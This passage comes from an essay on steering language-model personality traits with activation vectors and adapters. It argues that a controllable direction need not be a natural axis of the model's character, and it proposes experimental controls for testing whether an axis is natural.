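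The adapters in *Persona Cartography* combined much more smoothly, but the two studies differ in too many ways to conclude adapters are better. Zeng and colleagues applied both directions at full strength, which may have pushed the activations well outside their usual range. A default trait could persist more easily under these conditions because it was already strong before steering.

### A controllable axis need not be a natural one

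Successful steering doesn't show that the model already had an axis for the trait, because it doesn't establish either of the conditions that make an axis natural for a model. The model's behaviour must vary along the axis when nobody intervenes, and other axes must describe this variation less well.

Very different directions can have the same effect on a model's behaviour. Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers, and only the first affects how kind its answers are. Adding (1, 3) makes the model exactly as much kinder as adding (1, −2), although the two directions are 135 degrees apart. A researcher who found either one might call it the kindness direction. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and many changes to their activations may have little effect on the trait. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable,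 and accept that a vector that works may not be the only or the complete representation of its trait.

Being able to combine traits makes it harder to tell which axes to prefer. If a researcher can control warmth and caution separately, they can also raise both together, or raise one while lowering the other. The sum and the difference are then just as controllable as warmth and caution. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis again, and it gets worse the more closely the combined effect of the adapters matches the sum of their separate effects.

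Training can also create a new dimension. A developer could probably train an adapter that makes a model polite in the first half of an answer and rude in the second. The adapter's effect could be scaled up and down, but this wouldn't show that politeness followed by rudeness is a basic dimension of the model's character. *Persona Cartography* found that adapters still worked well when the change to each weight matrix was restricted to a single direction. This shows that a simple change can be enough, but the same restriction might also work for an arbitrary habit.

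Comparing a trait with artificial groups of behaviours would give better evidence. A researcher could list 20 behaviours that belong to conscientiousness, such as checking calculations, keeping to a word limit and admitting an unfinished task, and train a model on ten of them. If conscientiousness is natural for the model, the other ten should change as well. The researcher would then do the same with 20 desirable behaviours picked at random from all five traits. If the untrained behaviours shift by 0.8 standard deviations in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the conscientious behaviours are connected in the model. If they shift by 0.8 in both cases, training has probably just made the model better behaved in general.

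Hunter and colleagues took a step in this direction. The side effects they found when they strengthened single traits suggest that the connections between traits in models only partly match those in humans.

The trait should also appear without training or steering. An axis found by factor analysis of ordinary conversations should predict the model's choices in new conversations, and steering along it should change those choices. Scores on the axis should agree more with an independent measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits, as in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Steering along the axis should also work better, or have fewer side effects, than steering along random directions or equal mixtures of two traits. The comparison with mixtures is particularly important for the Big Five, because it is the only one of these checks that directly tests where the axes point.

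The Assistant Axis comes closer to meeting these conditions than any Big Five trait, because it lies near the largest difference between characters and can be used to steer a model. But Lu and colleagues' steering experiments weren't designed to compare the axis with equal mixtures of it and other components.
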